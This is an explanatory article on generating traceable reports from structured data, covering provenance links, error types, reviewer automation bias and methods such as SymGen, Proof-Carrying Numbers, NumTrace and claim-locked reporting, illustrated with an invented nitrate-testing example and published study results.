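# Traceable reports from structured data: linking each generated claim to its record and keeping an expert as signatory

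## How a report is drafted from data, checked and signed

Data-to-text generation is the automatic writing of reports from structured data such as laboratory measurements, trial tables, sensor logs or share prices. It is a branch of natural language generation, the area of artificial intelligence that deals with producing text. The field is decades older than today's language models, and a weather forecast generator was in daily use from 1992. In many fields, the software's text is only a draft, which a chemist, physician or engineer reads, corrects and approves. That person is the signatory and is responsible for the content from then on.

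Provenance links and the signatory's own reading are the two safeguards that protect people who rely on the report from a faulty draft. A provenance link is a stored pointer from a statement or number in the report to the record or calculation it came from. Links can make the signatory's reading easier, but they cannot replace it. A signature looks the same whether or not the reading was careful, so the central question is whether an expert's signature shows that someone checked the report.

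### From records to signature

In an invented example, a water supplier wants to know whether nitrate in three wells stays under a limit of 50 milligrams per litre (mg/L). The laboratory measured 42 ± 3 mg/L in well A and 54 ± 6 mg/L in well B. Nobody sampled well C. The ± figure means that, at a stated level of confidence, the laboratory expects the true value to lie between 39 and 45 mg/L in well A and between 48 and 60 mg/L in well B. Each measurement is a record, which is one identifiable entry in the source data, with its sample, unit, time and uncertainty.

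The software first computes the results. Here it compares each interval with the limit and finds that A's is entirely below 50, while B's straddles it. A larger job would also involve filtering noise and detecting trends. Language models were poorly suited to this work, at least in 2023. Reiter (2023) reported that everyone he had recently asked, in universities and companies, advised doing the analysis outside the model and giving it the results.

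The next step is content selection, which means deciding which facts the report will state. This is harder with a laboratory's four hundred results than with three wells, because a two-page report has to leave most of them out. The right choice depends on who will read the report. *Natural Language Generation* (Reiter, 2025) gives the example of weather forecasts produced from the same kind of data for different readers. Pilots need wind speeds at several altitudes, while the general public needs only the wind at ground level.

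Then the system puts the selected facts into sentences. A language model may write each sentence in full, including the digits. Alternatively, in rendering, software inserts the stored values into the text, so no model chooses the digits. A sound report on the wells might read: "Nitrate in well A was 42 ± 3 mg/L, below the limit of 50. Well B measured 54 ± 6 mg/L; the interval includes the limit, so it is unclear from this measurement whether the well exceeds it. Well C was not sampled."

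Finally, an expert reviews the draft and signs it. This arrangement is old. In *Building Natural Language Generation Systems*, Reiter (1996) noted that the systems of that time most often helped human authors write routine documents such as business letters and weather reports. By signing, the expert takes on responsibilities that vary with the field and its law.

### From hand-written rules to language models

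Kukich's *Design of a Knowledge-Based Report Generator* (1983) describes Ana, a program that wrote stock market summaries from half-hourly Dow Jones figures. Ana used 120 rules to infer messages from the data, for instance that the market was "mixed" when the Dow rose although more shares had fallen than risen. Another 16 rules put the messages in order, and 109 more turned them into sentences using 519 ready-made phrases. Kukich printed two reports on the same day's trading. One has "brisk trading" where the other has "active trading", but the figures are identical because the rules had fixed them before any choice of phrase. Ana also could not add anything from outside its database, so it could give Eastman Kodak's closing price but not mention that the company had announced a new film.

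Reiter and Dale's 2000 textbook, *Building Natural Language Generation Systems*, set out the same division of labour in general form: planning the document, choosing words and sentence structures, and producing correct grammar. Horacek, reviewing the book, valued its comparison of ways to represent a sentence before it becomes text, from bare propositions to canned phrases. Developers of such systems could inspect, test and change every decision, but the work was laborious because a system with wide coverage may need thousands of rules. Simple templates tend to produce formulaic prose.

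Neural systems of the 2010s learned content selection and wording together, from examples of data paired with text. They were easier to extend and their wording was freer, but developers could no longer see the decisions made between data and text, and the output was much less accurate. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, had three paid annotators mark every mistake in 21 basketball stories from three neural systems. The stories averaged 289 words, and the annotators found 418 errors, about 20 per story.

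Language models then removed the need for paired examples, since a prompt can be enough, and they make fewer mistakes. Reiter (2024) still held that where accuracy matters, nobody could use their output without human supervision, checking and editing. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, adds that their texts are now almost always fluent, so evaluators have turned from readability to accuracy, omissions and fitness for the context. Fluency can make errors harder for a reviewer to notice. During their pilot work, Thomson and Reiter found a story generated by a neural system in which a player's late effort gave his team "a commanding Game 1 loss". A reviewer can spot that mistake without a link to the record, but nothing in a fluent sentence that names the wrong well shows that it is wrong.

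Several recent designs try to regain the control that older rule-based systems gave, without the work of writing rules. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, in which the model writes placeholders and software fills in the values. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and fixes each statistical claim before the model writes anything.

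### Six errors in the nitrate report

A claim is one statement in a report that a reader can check as true or false against the records. The draft on the three wells could go wrong in at least these ways:

| Error | In the draft | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | "Well A contained 24 mg/L." | The record gives 42. |
| Right number, wrong well | "Well A contained 54 mg/L." | 54 is the value for well B. |
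| Reversed direction | "At 42 mg/L, well A is above the limit." | 42 is below 50. |
| Overstated claim | "Well B exceeds the limit." | The interval runs from 48 to 60. |
| Omission | Sentences on A and B, none on C | The supplier asked about three wells. |
| Error already in the record | "Well A contained 42 mg/L." | The instrument read 62 and a technician typed 42. |

Most of these have counterparts in the basketball stories. Of the 418 errors, 184 were wrong numbers, 105 were wrong names (of people, places, teams or days) and 80 were wrong words, including reversals such as "out-scored" for a team that had the lower score. Whether an error counts as a wrong number or a misattached one is partly a convention. Thomson and Reiter imagine a sentence that credits one player with another's 30 points and 6 rebounds. An annotator could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name, and they ask annotators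 to choose the marking with fewer mistakes. "Well A contained 54 mg/L" could likewise be corrected by changing the number or the name, and the reviewer has to look at the records to know which to change.

Overstatement is harder to identify, because every word and number in the sentence may come from the source. Fan and colleagues group it with drifting numbers and reversed directions under the name "statistical claim distortion", and treat all three as current problems in reports by language models. Whether "exceeds" overstates the result for well B also depends on a rule that is not part of the measurement. If the laboratory and the supplier had agreed in advance to compare the value with the limit and ignore the uncertainty, "exceeds" would be the right word. A reviewer who does not know which rule applies cannot judge the sentence, even if it is correctly linked to its record.

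Thomson and Reiter's count excludes omissions because their annotators marked errors in the text, and a missing fact leaves nothing to mark. The count is therefore little evidence of how often omissions happen. Reiter's impression, from talking to people who built such systems in 2023, was that omissions and invented content both became more common as texts got longer.

### What a link to the record can settle

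Checking the nitrate report means asking separately whether each claim matches the record, whether the record is right, and whether the report includes what matters.

Links help readers check only whether a claim matches its record, and they make some errors easier to find than others. A reader who clicks on "24" and lands on 42 has found the error, though rendering would have prevented it. The link from "Well A contained 54 mg/L" opens a record that does hold 54, so the reader must also check the well's name. In the reversed sentence, the number is correct but the word "above" is wrong, and a system that links only numbers provides no link for that word. For well B, if the link shows only the value, the reader sees 54 against a limit of 50 and accepts the claim. If it opens the whole record, the reader also sees the ± 6 but still has to know what it implies.

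Some numbers in a report are calculated and don't appear in any record. In Ana's summary, the Dow gave up a gain of 16.28 points, a figure absent from the half-hourly data. It is the difference between the level at 2:30 pm, 1100.07, and the previous day's close, 1083.79. A useful link for such a number has to lead to the subtraction and both inputs.

The link may also be wrong. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues point out that when two fields hold the same value, a system can print the right number but link it to the wrong field. If well A's reading had also been 42 in the previous quarter, a link to that older record would look correct.

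A claim can match its record and still be wrong, because the record itself can be wrong. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues design their method for data "known (or assumed) to be trustworthy", and it depends heavily on that assumption. If the technician has typed 42 for 62, the claim and the record will both show 42. Extending the links back to the instrument's own output would expose the typing error. It would not reveal that someone had swapped the bottles from A and B at the wellhead, because every later record would be consistent and false. Catching a swap takes a repeat sample, or a hydrologist who knows the wells and finds the result odd.

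A statement can also be true without being supported by the data. If the data show only that the Memphis team played at home, a story that places the game in Memphis is very probably correct, but it adds a fact the data do not contain. Thomson and Reiter chose to mark statements that were untrue rather than those absent from the data, because they thought this was closer to what users want, though they acknowledged that others disagree. For a signed report, there is a good case for the stricter test of marking anything absent from the data. A draft's statement that well C had run dry might be true, but the signatory would have no record to support it.

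Links from claims to records can't show what a report has left out. The draft makes no claim about well C, so there is no link to check. Every sentence about wells A and B could be linked correctly while the supplier still believed that all three wells had been covered. Finding the gap requires a separate list of what the report should contain, in this case the sampling plan, which includes all three wells. Software can easily compare the plan with the draft. For anything not on a list, such as a slow rise in well A over five years, the report depends on the expert's judgement.

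### Automation bias and the signature

All of this assumes that the reviewer uses the links and thinks about what they show. The main reason to doubt this is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies on physicians and AI, traces the idea from human factors research in aviation to the study of clinical decision support.

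Human-factors researchers distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output despite available contrary information, as when the chemist signs "well B exceeds the limit" with 54 ± 6 on the same screen. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice something because the machine gave no prompt, as when the chemist does not think of well C because the draft never mentions it. The term refers here to the reviewer's failure to notice, not to the fact missing from the report. Sánchez cites two experiments, one fitting each form, that used medical images rather than reports from structured data. In one, radiologists reading mammograms tended to adopt wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. In the other, breast-screening readers found fewer of the cancers that the AI had failed to flag than they did when reading unaided.

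Sánchez considers it plausible that the fluency of language models makes this worse, but notes that none of the studies in the review tested it directly. The problem also arises with human advice. In one experiment on diagnosis, physicians given the same wrong advice did about equally badly whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. Senior staff who sign junior staff's drafts have presumably always run some of this risk.

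Better drafts still need checking. Reiter argues that a medical system is not acceptable if 0.1% of its outputs are harmful, even if the other 99.9% are good. If human reviewers are to catch the harmful outputs, they have to find one bad draft in a thousand, after a long run of checks that found nothing.

The signature at the bottom shows the same name and date whether the chemist opened every record or only skimmed the first paragraph. A log of which links the reviewer opened would give more evidence of checking, though a reviewer can open a record without understanding it. The most direct test of the review is to put deliberate mistakes, called seeded errors, into drafts and count how many the reviewers find before they sign.

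## SymGen: the model writes placeholders and software fills in the values

In SymGen, the language model writes placeholders and software replaces them with values from the data. Each placeholder is the name of a data field, so it also links the value to its source. The model still chooses the field and writes all the words around it.

### Placeholders, values and sums

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues describe the source data as a set of pairs, d = {(f₁, v₁), …, (fₙ, vₙ)}, where each f is the name of a field and each v is its value. Normally a model reads the data and an instruction and produces a string of words. In SymGen it produces a string that mixes words with field names. A parser, which is a program that reads text according to fixed rules, then replaces each field name with its value. The nitrate data might look like this:

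```
well_a.nitrate = 42    well_a.uncertainty = 3    well_a.unit = mg/L
well_b.nitrate = 54    well_b.uncertainty = 6    well_b.unit = mg/L
limit = 50
```

The model would write:

```
Nitrate in well A was {{ well_a.nitrate }} ± {{ well_a.uncertainty }}
{{ well_a.unit }}, below the limit of {{ limit }}.
```

The parser turns this into "Nitrate in well A was 42 ± 3 mg/L, below the limit of 50." A reader who hovers over "42" sees which field it came from. The model wrote "well A" and "below" itself, so they have no link.

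SymGen worked poorly when most of the data sat in numbered lists, so the researchers rearranged their basketball data to give every value a descriptive name. They think a model can more easily write `box_score.shabazz_napier.fgm`, for the shots Shabazz Napier made, than `box_scores[1][5]`. A laboratory that keeps its results in unlabelled spreadsheet rows would probably have to name each result before using SymGen.

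SymGen can prompt the model directly, to write the text with placeholders straight away, or indirectly, to write an ordinary report first and then rewrite it with placeholders. Indirect prompting should preserve the quality of the prose but costs roughly twice as much. GPT-3.5 often skipped the ordinary report even when told to write it, so the researchers used indirect prompting only with GPT-4. Both prompts ask for placeholders "when possible", and any number the model writes as plain digits stays in the report without a link.

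A placeholder can also contain a calculation. To state how far well A is below the limit, the model would write `{{ limit - well_a.nitrate }}` and the software would print 8, with a link to the calculation.

Leaving the arithmetic to software helps when the numbers are large. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 200 school mathematics problems, and it solved 95% of them with or without placeholders. When they replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits, it solved 75% with placeholders and 64% when it calculated in ordinary text. The model still has to choose the right formula. In one faulty output it added 1 to the values for no good reason, but anyone who opened the placeholder could see the "+ 1".

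### Text quality and failed placeholders

The researchers tested SymGen in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. They used two datasets to compare it with the same models writing ordinary text. SynthBio contains 364 invented people with about 19 fields each. Rotowire contains basketball games with about 644 fields each, and the researchers used 100 games.

They scored the texts partly with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. These are GPT-4's scores with worked examples in the prompt:

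| | Ordinary text | Direct placeholders | Indirect placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthBio | 32.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 |
| Rotowire | 9.1 | 7.0 | 8.3 |

Placeholders therefore did little harm to the wording, and may have improved it on the simpler data. But BLEU measures accuracy poorly, because a single wrong digit barely changes the score.

A test on obituaries came closer to measuring accuracy. The researchers took the records of 167 famous scientists and made additional copies with some facts changed, such as the place of birth, to see whether GPT-3.5 would report the altered data or what it had learned in training. They then had GPT-3.5 answer questions using only the finished obituaries. Without examples in the prompt, 71.8% of the answers matched the data when the obituaries were written with placeholders, and 69.1% when they were not. With examples, the figures were 78.6% and 79.3%.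 These results suggest that placeholders did not make GPT-3.5 much more faithful to surprising data. The placeholder versions also left slightly more questions unanswered, which the researchers took as a sign that they contained slightly less information.

If a placeholder names a field that does not exist, the parser prints "undefined" in its place. A syntax error can stop the parser, and the reader then sees only a notice that the text is not available. At most 4% of the SynthBio and Rotowire texts had either error. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues write that examples in the prompt tend to reduce these errors, but in their GPT-3.5 results, adding an example lowered the rate on Rotowire from 4% to zero and raised it on SynthBio from 0.3% to 3.3%.

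GPT-3.5 gave acceptable answers to 94% of 32 questions about company finances when it wrote ordinary text, but to only 66% when it wrote placeholders without being shown examples. Most of the faulty placeholders involved one field, `50DayMovingAverage`, probably because the template language does not accept names that start with a digit. These failures are less dangerous than a plausible wrong number because a reviewer can hardly miss "undefined" in the middle of a sentence.

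### Linking during writing and linking afterwards

A placeholder can also render without error and still name the wrong field. To measure how often this happens, three of the researchers read summaries of 20 basketball games and judged whether each reference was the right one for its sentence. They judged 99.77% of the references correct for GPT-3.5 and 99.52% for GPT-4.

SymGen was compared with a simple method that adds links after the text is written. Software searches the text for each value in the data and links every occurrence to that value's field. Only 35.40% of these links were correct for GPT-3.5 and 46.10% for GPT-4.

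The search fails because many fields hold the same value. In one of the games, Luol Deng of Miami scored 9 points and took 9 shots, and the opposing team had lost 9 games that season. A program that looks only for "9" cannot tell which of these fields a "9" in the text refers to. SymGen needs no search because the model names the field as it writes the sentence. A laboratory would have the same problem with searching if dozens of its results were at the detection limit and all read "<0.5".

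The 99% figures cover only the references that the model wrote, so a number typed as plain digits does not lower the score. They also come from 20 games, judged by people who had built the system. If errors were independent, a report with 100 references would have at least one wrong reference about a fifth of the time at GPT-3.5's error rate, and nearly two fifths of the time at GPT-4's.

More careful methods of linking claims to records after the text is written do better than a text search. *TraceBack* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to narrow a table to the relevant rows and columns, split the question into smaller ones, and find the cells that answer each. It includes the cells used in a calculation as well as those that appear in the answer. If an answer says an event lasted 50 seconds, the system has to find the start and end times, although neither appears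 in the answer.

They tested this on about 1,500 answers for which people had marked the supporting cells, measuring precision (the share of linked cells that were needed) and recall (the share of needed cells that the system linked). On one set of Wikipedia tables, precision was 90% and recall 79%. On tables from airlines' annual reports, recall was 95% but precision only 52%, so nearly half the linked cells were unnecessary and a reviewer would have to work out which ones matter. These figures are not directly comparable with SymGen's because the texts and scoring differ.

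Asking a model for its sources can work much worse. *ViTaB-A* (Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) gave openly available models a table, a question and the correct answer, and asked which cells supported the answer. Models with about 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, identified the cells 26% of the time in plain-text tables. In JSON, a common format for nested data, they did so less than 1% of the time, although they could answer about 55% of the questions in either format. The results are limited evidence about today's largest models, but they show that a model can give a correct answer and then point to the wrong evidence for it. The models also had to give coordinates such as B3, whereas SymGen uses descriptive names.

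### Correct numbers in false sentences

When SymGen refers to the wrong field, the result can look normal, as with well B's 54 in a sentence about well A. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues created a similar mistake for their system's testers to practice on. The text says Stephen Curry scored 38 points, when he scored 37. Hovering over "38" shows that the number is his team's three-point shooting percentage. The link reveals the mistake only to a reader who opens it and reads the field name.

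The interface highlights linked text so that readers can concentrate on the rest, according to *Making it easier to verify an AI model’s responses*, a news story from MIT EECS, the department where most of the team worked. This is a sensible way to find unsupported statements, but text with a wrong reference is highlighted too, so readers may check it less closely. MIT EECS acknowledges that a model could cite an incorrect variable without the human checker noticing.

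The words around a correct number can also be false. In one summary printed by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote without placeholders that the Atlanta Hawks took the lead in the first quarter and "maintained their lead throughout the game". But Atlanta scored 28 and 14 points in the first two quarters and Orlando scored 16 and 29, so Orlando led 45 to 42 at half-time. Placeholders for all the scores would not have corrected this error, because it is in words that don't refer to any single field.

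### Checking a number before marking it as verified

Some later designs add a separate check before the reader sees the text. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes that the model type the number itself and tag it with a record's identifier. Each record holds a quantity, the country or other entity it describes, a time, a value and a unit. Software looks up the record, converts the displayed number to the record's unit and compares it with the record's value under a rule chosen in advance.

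Suppose a fourth well, D, has a stored value of 50.4 mg/L. The four rules would treat it as follows:

| Rule | A number passes if | Example for well D |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | it equals the stored value | "50.4" passes and "50" fails |
| Rounded | both values agree after rounding to a set number of decimals | with no decimals, "50" passes |
| Alias | multiplying it by a permitted factor gives the stored value | "0.0504" (in g/L) passes with a factor of 1,000 |
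| Tolerance | it is within a set distance and the text has a word such as "about" | with a distance of 2, "about 49" passes and "49" fails |

A number that passes gets a "verified" mark. One that fails stays in the text with a warning, and one without a tag appears with no mark, even if it is correct. The display software adds the marks, so a model cannot create one by typing a tick. In Solatorio's demonstration, the stored growth rate of the Philippine economy is 5.69201612823412% and the model writes 5.69%. Under the exact rule this gets a warning, although few economists would call the rounding an error. A rule that is too strict can fill a draft with warnings that reviewers learn to ignore.

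A loose rule can hide the fact that a value is over a limit. Well D's stored value is 50.4, above the limit of 50, but the rounding rule accepts "50" and the tolerance rule accepts "about 49". When the rounding rule allows no decimals, it even accepts "49.6", because it rounds both numbers to 50. A safer version would round only the stored value, to as many decimals as the report shows, and require the digits to match. That would reject "49.6" but still accept "50", so a laboratory reporting against a legal limit needs a rule for values close to it. Solatorio suggests that data providers publish such rules with their data, for instance exact equality for drug doses and one decimal place for economic growth.

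Tolerance here is how far the displayed number may differ from the record. It is separate from measurement uncertainty, such as the ± 6 for well B, which the report has to print as its own value.

The "verified" mark shows only that a number matches the record it is tagged with. If the model writes "Well A contained 54 mg/L" but tags the number with well B's record, and that record also contains 54, the number gets the mark. The check can also miss wrong units. In Solatorio's sample prompt, the tag surrounds the digits but not "USD", so a check on the tagged text alone would not detect the wrong currency. The design does not yet cover calculated values, and it depends on the model to add the tags. Solatorio proves that a marked number always matches some record under the chosen rule, but he mentions only early experiments on how reliably models add tags and gives no figures.

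*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) checks the meaning of a number separately from its digits. The value check tests whether the digits and any arithmetic match the source. The binding check tests whether the number belongs to the entity, concept, period, unit and scope that the sentence gives it. A third check tests whether the cited source is authoritative and supports both the value and the binding. When asked how many shares in a games company the Point72 group of investment firms held, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 256. The answer passes the value check because 256 is in the filing, but it fails the other two because 256 is the holding of one firm, and the group as a whole held 2,854,645 shares.

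Zhu and colleagues found that errors of this sort, with a correct value but a wrong binding, made up between 67.5% and 81.8% of the failing claims from three current systems, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These shares include correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. The questions also contain deliberate traps, such as filings that gave values in thousands of dollars until January 2023 and in dollars afterwards. The systems wrote the numbers themselves, so this was not a test of SymGen. The result is still a warning for SymGen, because placeholders prevent copying errors, which were the smaller part of the problem.

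Checking the binding takes more preparation than comparing digits. Zhu and colleagues listed 216 rules that affected their reference answers, and 194 were their own choices where another reasonable choice could have given a different value. A water laboratory has an easier task, because its records already name the well, the date and the unit, and software can compare these with the sentence. The model would still decide which results to mention, an objection Fan and colleagues make to templates in which a model picks the values for the slots.

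## Claim-locked reporting: each statistical claim is fixed before the text is written

In claim-locked reporting, a method Fan and colleagues published in August 2026, software rather than the model chooses which results to report. Before the model writes anything, the software lists the permitted statistical claims and fixes each claim's source, numbers and direction, and how strongly the report may word it. The model then writes only the sentences that connect the claims.

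SymGen has no comparable limit on the strength of claims, and language models tend to overstate results. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. It counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped quantities ("62% of patients improved" becoming "the drug helps patients"), used the present tense or recommended an action. Summaries from six of the ten models, all except GPT-3.5 and the three Claude models, contained broad conclusions significantly more often than the original abstracts did. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely. The newest of these models date from early 2025, but the result suggests that a prompt is a weak way to control the strength of claims.

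### Building the ledger

The process starts from what Fan and colleagues call the evidence record, the full set of results that an ordinary statistical analysis has already produced. A program called the claim builder turns these results into a claim ledger, a structured list of the claims the report may make. The builder adds a claim only if it can link every required field to a result. It adds a claim that the analysis demonstrates a causal mechanism only if a result explicitly supports it.

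Next, a risk auditor compares each claim with a list of known hazards and tags the claim with any that apply. In brain imaging, one hazard is that people move their heads in the scanner, which can produce false correlations. Another is choosing a brain region because it showed an effect and then measuring the effect in the same data. The auditor can't edit the ledger. A policy controller acts on the auditor's tags by lowering a claim's permitted strength or banning the claim, but it can never raise a claim's strength. It also writes instructions for the model.

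This one-way rule is cautious, but the outcome depends on the starting level. For claims about how a brain-imaging result fits the existing literature, that level comes from a label assigned with a language model's help. Only a matching risk tag can correct a label that is too generous, and nothing can correct one that is too strict. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested 22 openly available models on grading the evidence behind medical claims on a four-level scale, and their answers were no better than chance. Those models were given only the claim, so a model that is also given the relevant studies may do better. Fan and colleagues recommend that experts assign or validate the labels in future.

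Finally, a renderer prints the numbers, tables and direction tags from the ledger, and the model adds short connecting paragraphs. If the model's output has the wrong format or lacks a required section, the system produces no report.

In a ledger for the nitrate report, the entry for well B would contain the values 54, 6 and 50 and the direction "undetermined". It would also list "exceeds the limit" as a forbidden phrase.

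### 10,041 connections, or 8

Fan and colleagues illustrate the method with a study of obesity and functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in two brain regions rises and falls together. They had scans of 248 obese and 180 normal-weight people. They divided the brain into 246 regions, which gives 30,135 pairs, and tested whether each pair's connection differed between the groups. After correcting for the number of tests, they found differences in 10,041 connections, a third of the total.

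A report could easily misrepresent this as an effect of obesity in its own right. The groups were defined by body mass index (BMI), with people at 30 or above counted as obese and people below 25 as normal weight. When the researchers added BMI to the statistical model, only 8 connections still differed. In a public dataset of 712 people, the number fell from 550 to zero. These results do not rule out a relationship between connectivity and body weight, because the group label and BMI carry much the same information, and the label explains almost nothing more once the model includes BMI.

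"10,041 connections differed between the groups" is therefore a true sentence, and SymGen would link its number to the right field. The mistake would lie in calling the difference an independent effect of obesity. The ledger entry prevents this by keeping both results in one claim:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | The models with and without BMI |
| Numbers | 10,041 connections before adjustment, 8 after, a fall of 99.9% |
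| Direction | The group difference disappears after adjustment |
| Risk tag | The group label comes from the variable used for adjustment |
| Permitted strength | Cautious |
| Forbidden wording | "independent obesity effect", "obesity-specific mechanism" |

The renderer prints the numbers and the direction, so the model cannot quote 10,041 and leave out 8. The limits on wording are less secure because they are instructions, which the model may fail to follow. Fan and colleagues do not describe searching the finished text for the forbidden phrases, although this check would be simple to add.

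### Agreement between runs

Fan and colleagues compared seven ways of writing reports from the same data. Two language models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each wrote every report several times, producing 20 brain-imaging reports and 800 clinical trial summaries per method. The closest rival to claim-locked reporting was a template in which the model chooses the values for the slots and software prints them.

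The main measure was how much the numbers in repeated reports overlapped. It divides the count of numbers that two reports share by the count of distinct numbers across both. If one draft on the wells contains 42, 50 and 54 and another contains only 42 and 50, they share two of three numbers, or 67%.

| Method | Shared numbers, brain imaging | Shared numbers, trials | Overstrong sentences per brain-imaging report | Reversed directions in 120 trial reports |
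|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 32.3% | 74.7% | 2.95 | 14 |
| Prompt asking for faithfulness | 26.0% | 85.9% | 1.95 | 10 |
| Fixed output structure | 22.0% | 90.0% | 1.85 | 13 |
| Citing blocks of evidence | 24.1% | 73.2% | 1.50 | 6 |
| Second pass to check the draft | 15.2% | 74.8% | 2.75 | 11 |
| Template filled by the model | 61.1% | 79.5% | 2.25 | 17 |
| Claim-locked | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.75 | 0 |

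Much of the high agreement is built in, because software that prints numbers from a fixed list will print the same ones each time. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on the gap between claim-locked reporting and the template, which also uses software to print its numbers. In brain imaging, that gap is 37.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.1 to 59.7, which is wide because there were few reports. On the trials, claim-locked reporting beat the template by 20.5 points, but the template was a weak baseline. A fixed output structure did better than the template, and claim-locked reporting beat it by 10 points.

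The temperature settings also made it harder for the other methods to give the same result on repeated runs. Temperature controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, and the researchers set it to 1.0 for Kimi and 0.7 for DeepSeek. A setting of zero would probably have made every method more repeatable. It might also have reduced overstatement, since Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7. A comparison at zero would show how much of the benefit a laboratory could get without building a ledger.

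Two reports can contain the same numbers and still contradict each other. If the correct values are 42 for well A and 54 for well B, a draft that swaps them would still score 100% against a correct report. The measure also treats numbers within 5% of each other as the same.

Agreement does not show that a report is correct either, as Fan and colleagues point out. A mistake in the claim builder would appear in every report. Such a mistake is more dangerous than an occasional slip if nobody notices it, but the laboratory would only have to correct it once.

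### What each part adds

Fan and colleagues also ran the system with some parts switched off. When the model received the ledger's claims but wrote the digits itself, agreement in brain imaging was 85.0%, compared with 61.1% for the template. Adding the renderer raised it to 98.0%, so most of the gain came from fixing which claims the report could make. On the trials, agreement was 90.3% without the renderer and 100% with it.

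The risk auditor and policy controller hardly changed the agreement, but they reduced the number of overstrong sentences per brain-imaging report from 1.40 to 0.75. Because the rest of the system stayed the same, this is the study's best evidence that limiting the strength of claims reduces overstatement. The comparison with other methods is harder to interpret because the model writes less text in claim-locked reporting and so has fewer opportunities to overstate.

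The automatic count is crude. It flags sentences that contain a word such as "robust" or "causal" without a hedge such as "may", so it can miss a paraphrase and can wrongly flag "not causal". Four auditors who did not know which method had produced each text also counted the overstrong sentences by hand. On average they found 2.55 per report for free writing, 1.85 for the template and 0.60 for claim-locked reporting. However, all the auditors were authors or members of the research team and may have recognised their own system's output. By the automatic count, claim-locked reports still contained about 0.75 overstrong sentences per report, which the signatory would have to find.

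Running the system takes relatively little computation and time. With DeepSeek as the writer, a claim-locked brain-imaging report took a median of 77 seconds and used 12,482 input tokens and 4,209 output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Free writing took 112 seconds and used 20,603 input tokens and 5,432 output tokens. The method with a second checking pass took 295 seconds and used more than three times as many tokens as claim-locked reporting. These figures exclude the work of designing the ledger.

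### The direction of a trial's result

The trial summaries used a dataset that DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues built from published articles (*Evidence Inference 2.0*, 2020). Doctors read each article and recorded whether a treatment, compared with an alternative, significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. They also marked the passage that supported the answer. The source for each summary was therefore labelled prose rather than a table of measurements.

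A reviewer who did not know which method had produced each report checked the direction stated in four reports per method for each of 30 trials. Of the 120 claim-locked reports, 116 gave the right direction, none reversed it and 4 were unclear. Of the 120 template reports, 102 gave the right direction, 17 reversed it and 1 was unclear. A second reviewer read 50 of the reports and agreed with the first on 49.

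The claim-locked system did not have to infer any of these directions, because the doctors' label was in the ledger before writing began. Fan and colleagues state that every method received the same evidence, so the other methods should have had the label too, yet their models still reversed it in 6 to 17 reports. The result shows that software can reproduce a known direction in a report more reliably than a model can, but it does not show that the system can find the direction in an article.

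The same label also served as the answer key. Additional doctors who checked the answers for DeYoung and colleagues judged 90% to 94% correct. Fan and colleagues kept only trials on which the annotators agreed, which should have removed many mistakes. If a wrong label remained, the claim-locked report would have repeated it and passed, while a report that followed the article would have counted as reversed. Because each method produced four reports per trial, a handful of difficult trials could account for most of the template's 17 reversals.

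Outside such a test, a person or a model has to supply the direction. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a small model on this dataset, and it chose the correct label out of three 92.7% of the time. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without that training, was right 87.5% of the time. Swapping the treatment and the alternative in the question should turn an increase into a decrease, but only 66.5% of the trained model's answers about a direction changed accordingly. A ledger filled by this model would lock some wrong directions into the reports.

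A laboratory could let the model fill in the easy cases and send the rest to a person. Of the 80% of answers in which Li's model was most confident, 2.6% were wrong. But the model does not return the passage that supports its answer, so the ledger would still lack a provenance link. The problem is much smaller with measurements, because ordinary software can compare numbers such as 42 and 50.

The test also excluded every trial that found no significant difference, because those trials had no direction for a report to reverse. This leaves out a large share of research. Li's model classified 519 of 1,218 test questions as finding no significant difference. Such results are also easy to overstate, for instance by writing that a drug "slightly improved" survival when the difference was not significant. Fan and colleagues say that these trials would need a neutral ledger entry that forbids any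 suggestion of a benefit. Well B needs a similar entry, and the trial results do not show how well the method would handle it.

### Numbers that match nothing in the data

One result looks worse for claim-locked reporting. An automatic check searched the evidence for every number in the trial reports and flagged those it could not find. It raised 0.23 flags per claim-locked report and only 0.11 per template report. The researchers then went through the flags by hand for three of the methods:

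| Method | Flags in 800 reports | Harmless mismatches | Errors in reading the text | Invented results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 213 | 149 | 17 | 47 |
| Template filled by the model | 89 | 55 | 14 | 20 |
| Claim-locked | 181 | 180 | 1 | 0 |

The harmless mismatches were numbers from metadata or from outside the text the check searched. With these excluded, the template invented results in 2.5% of reports and claim-locked reporting in none, so the raw flags gave the wrong ranking. The accompanying discussion says claim-locked reporting had the most flags, but free writing had more. Fan and colleagues sorted the flags themselves and mention neither blinding nor a second reader.

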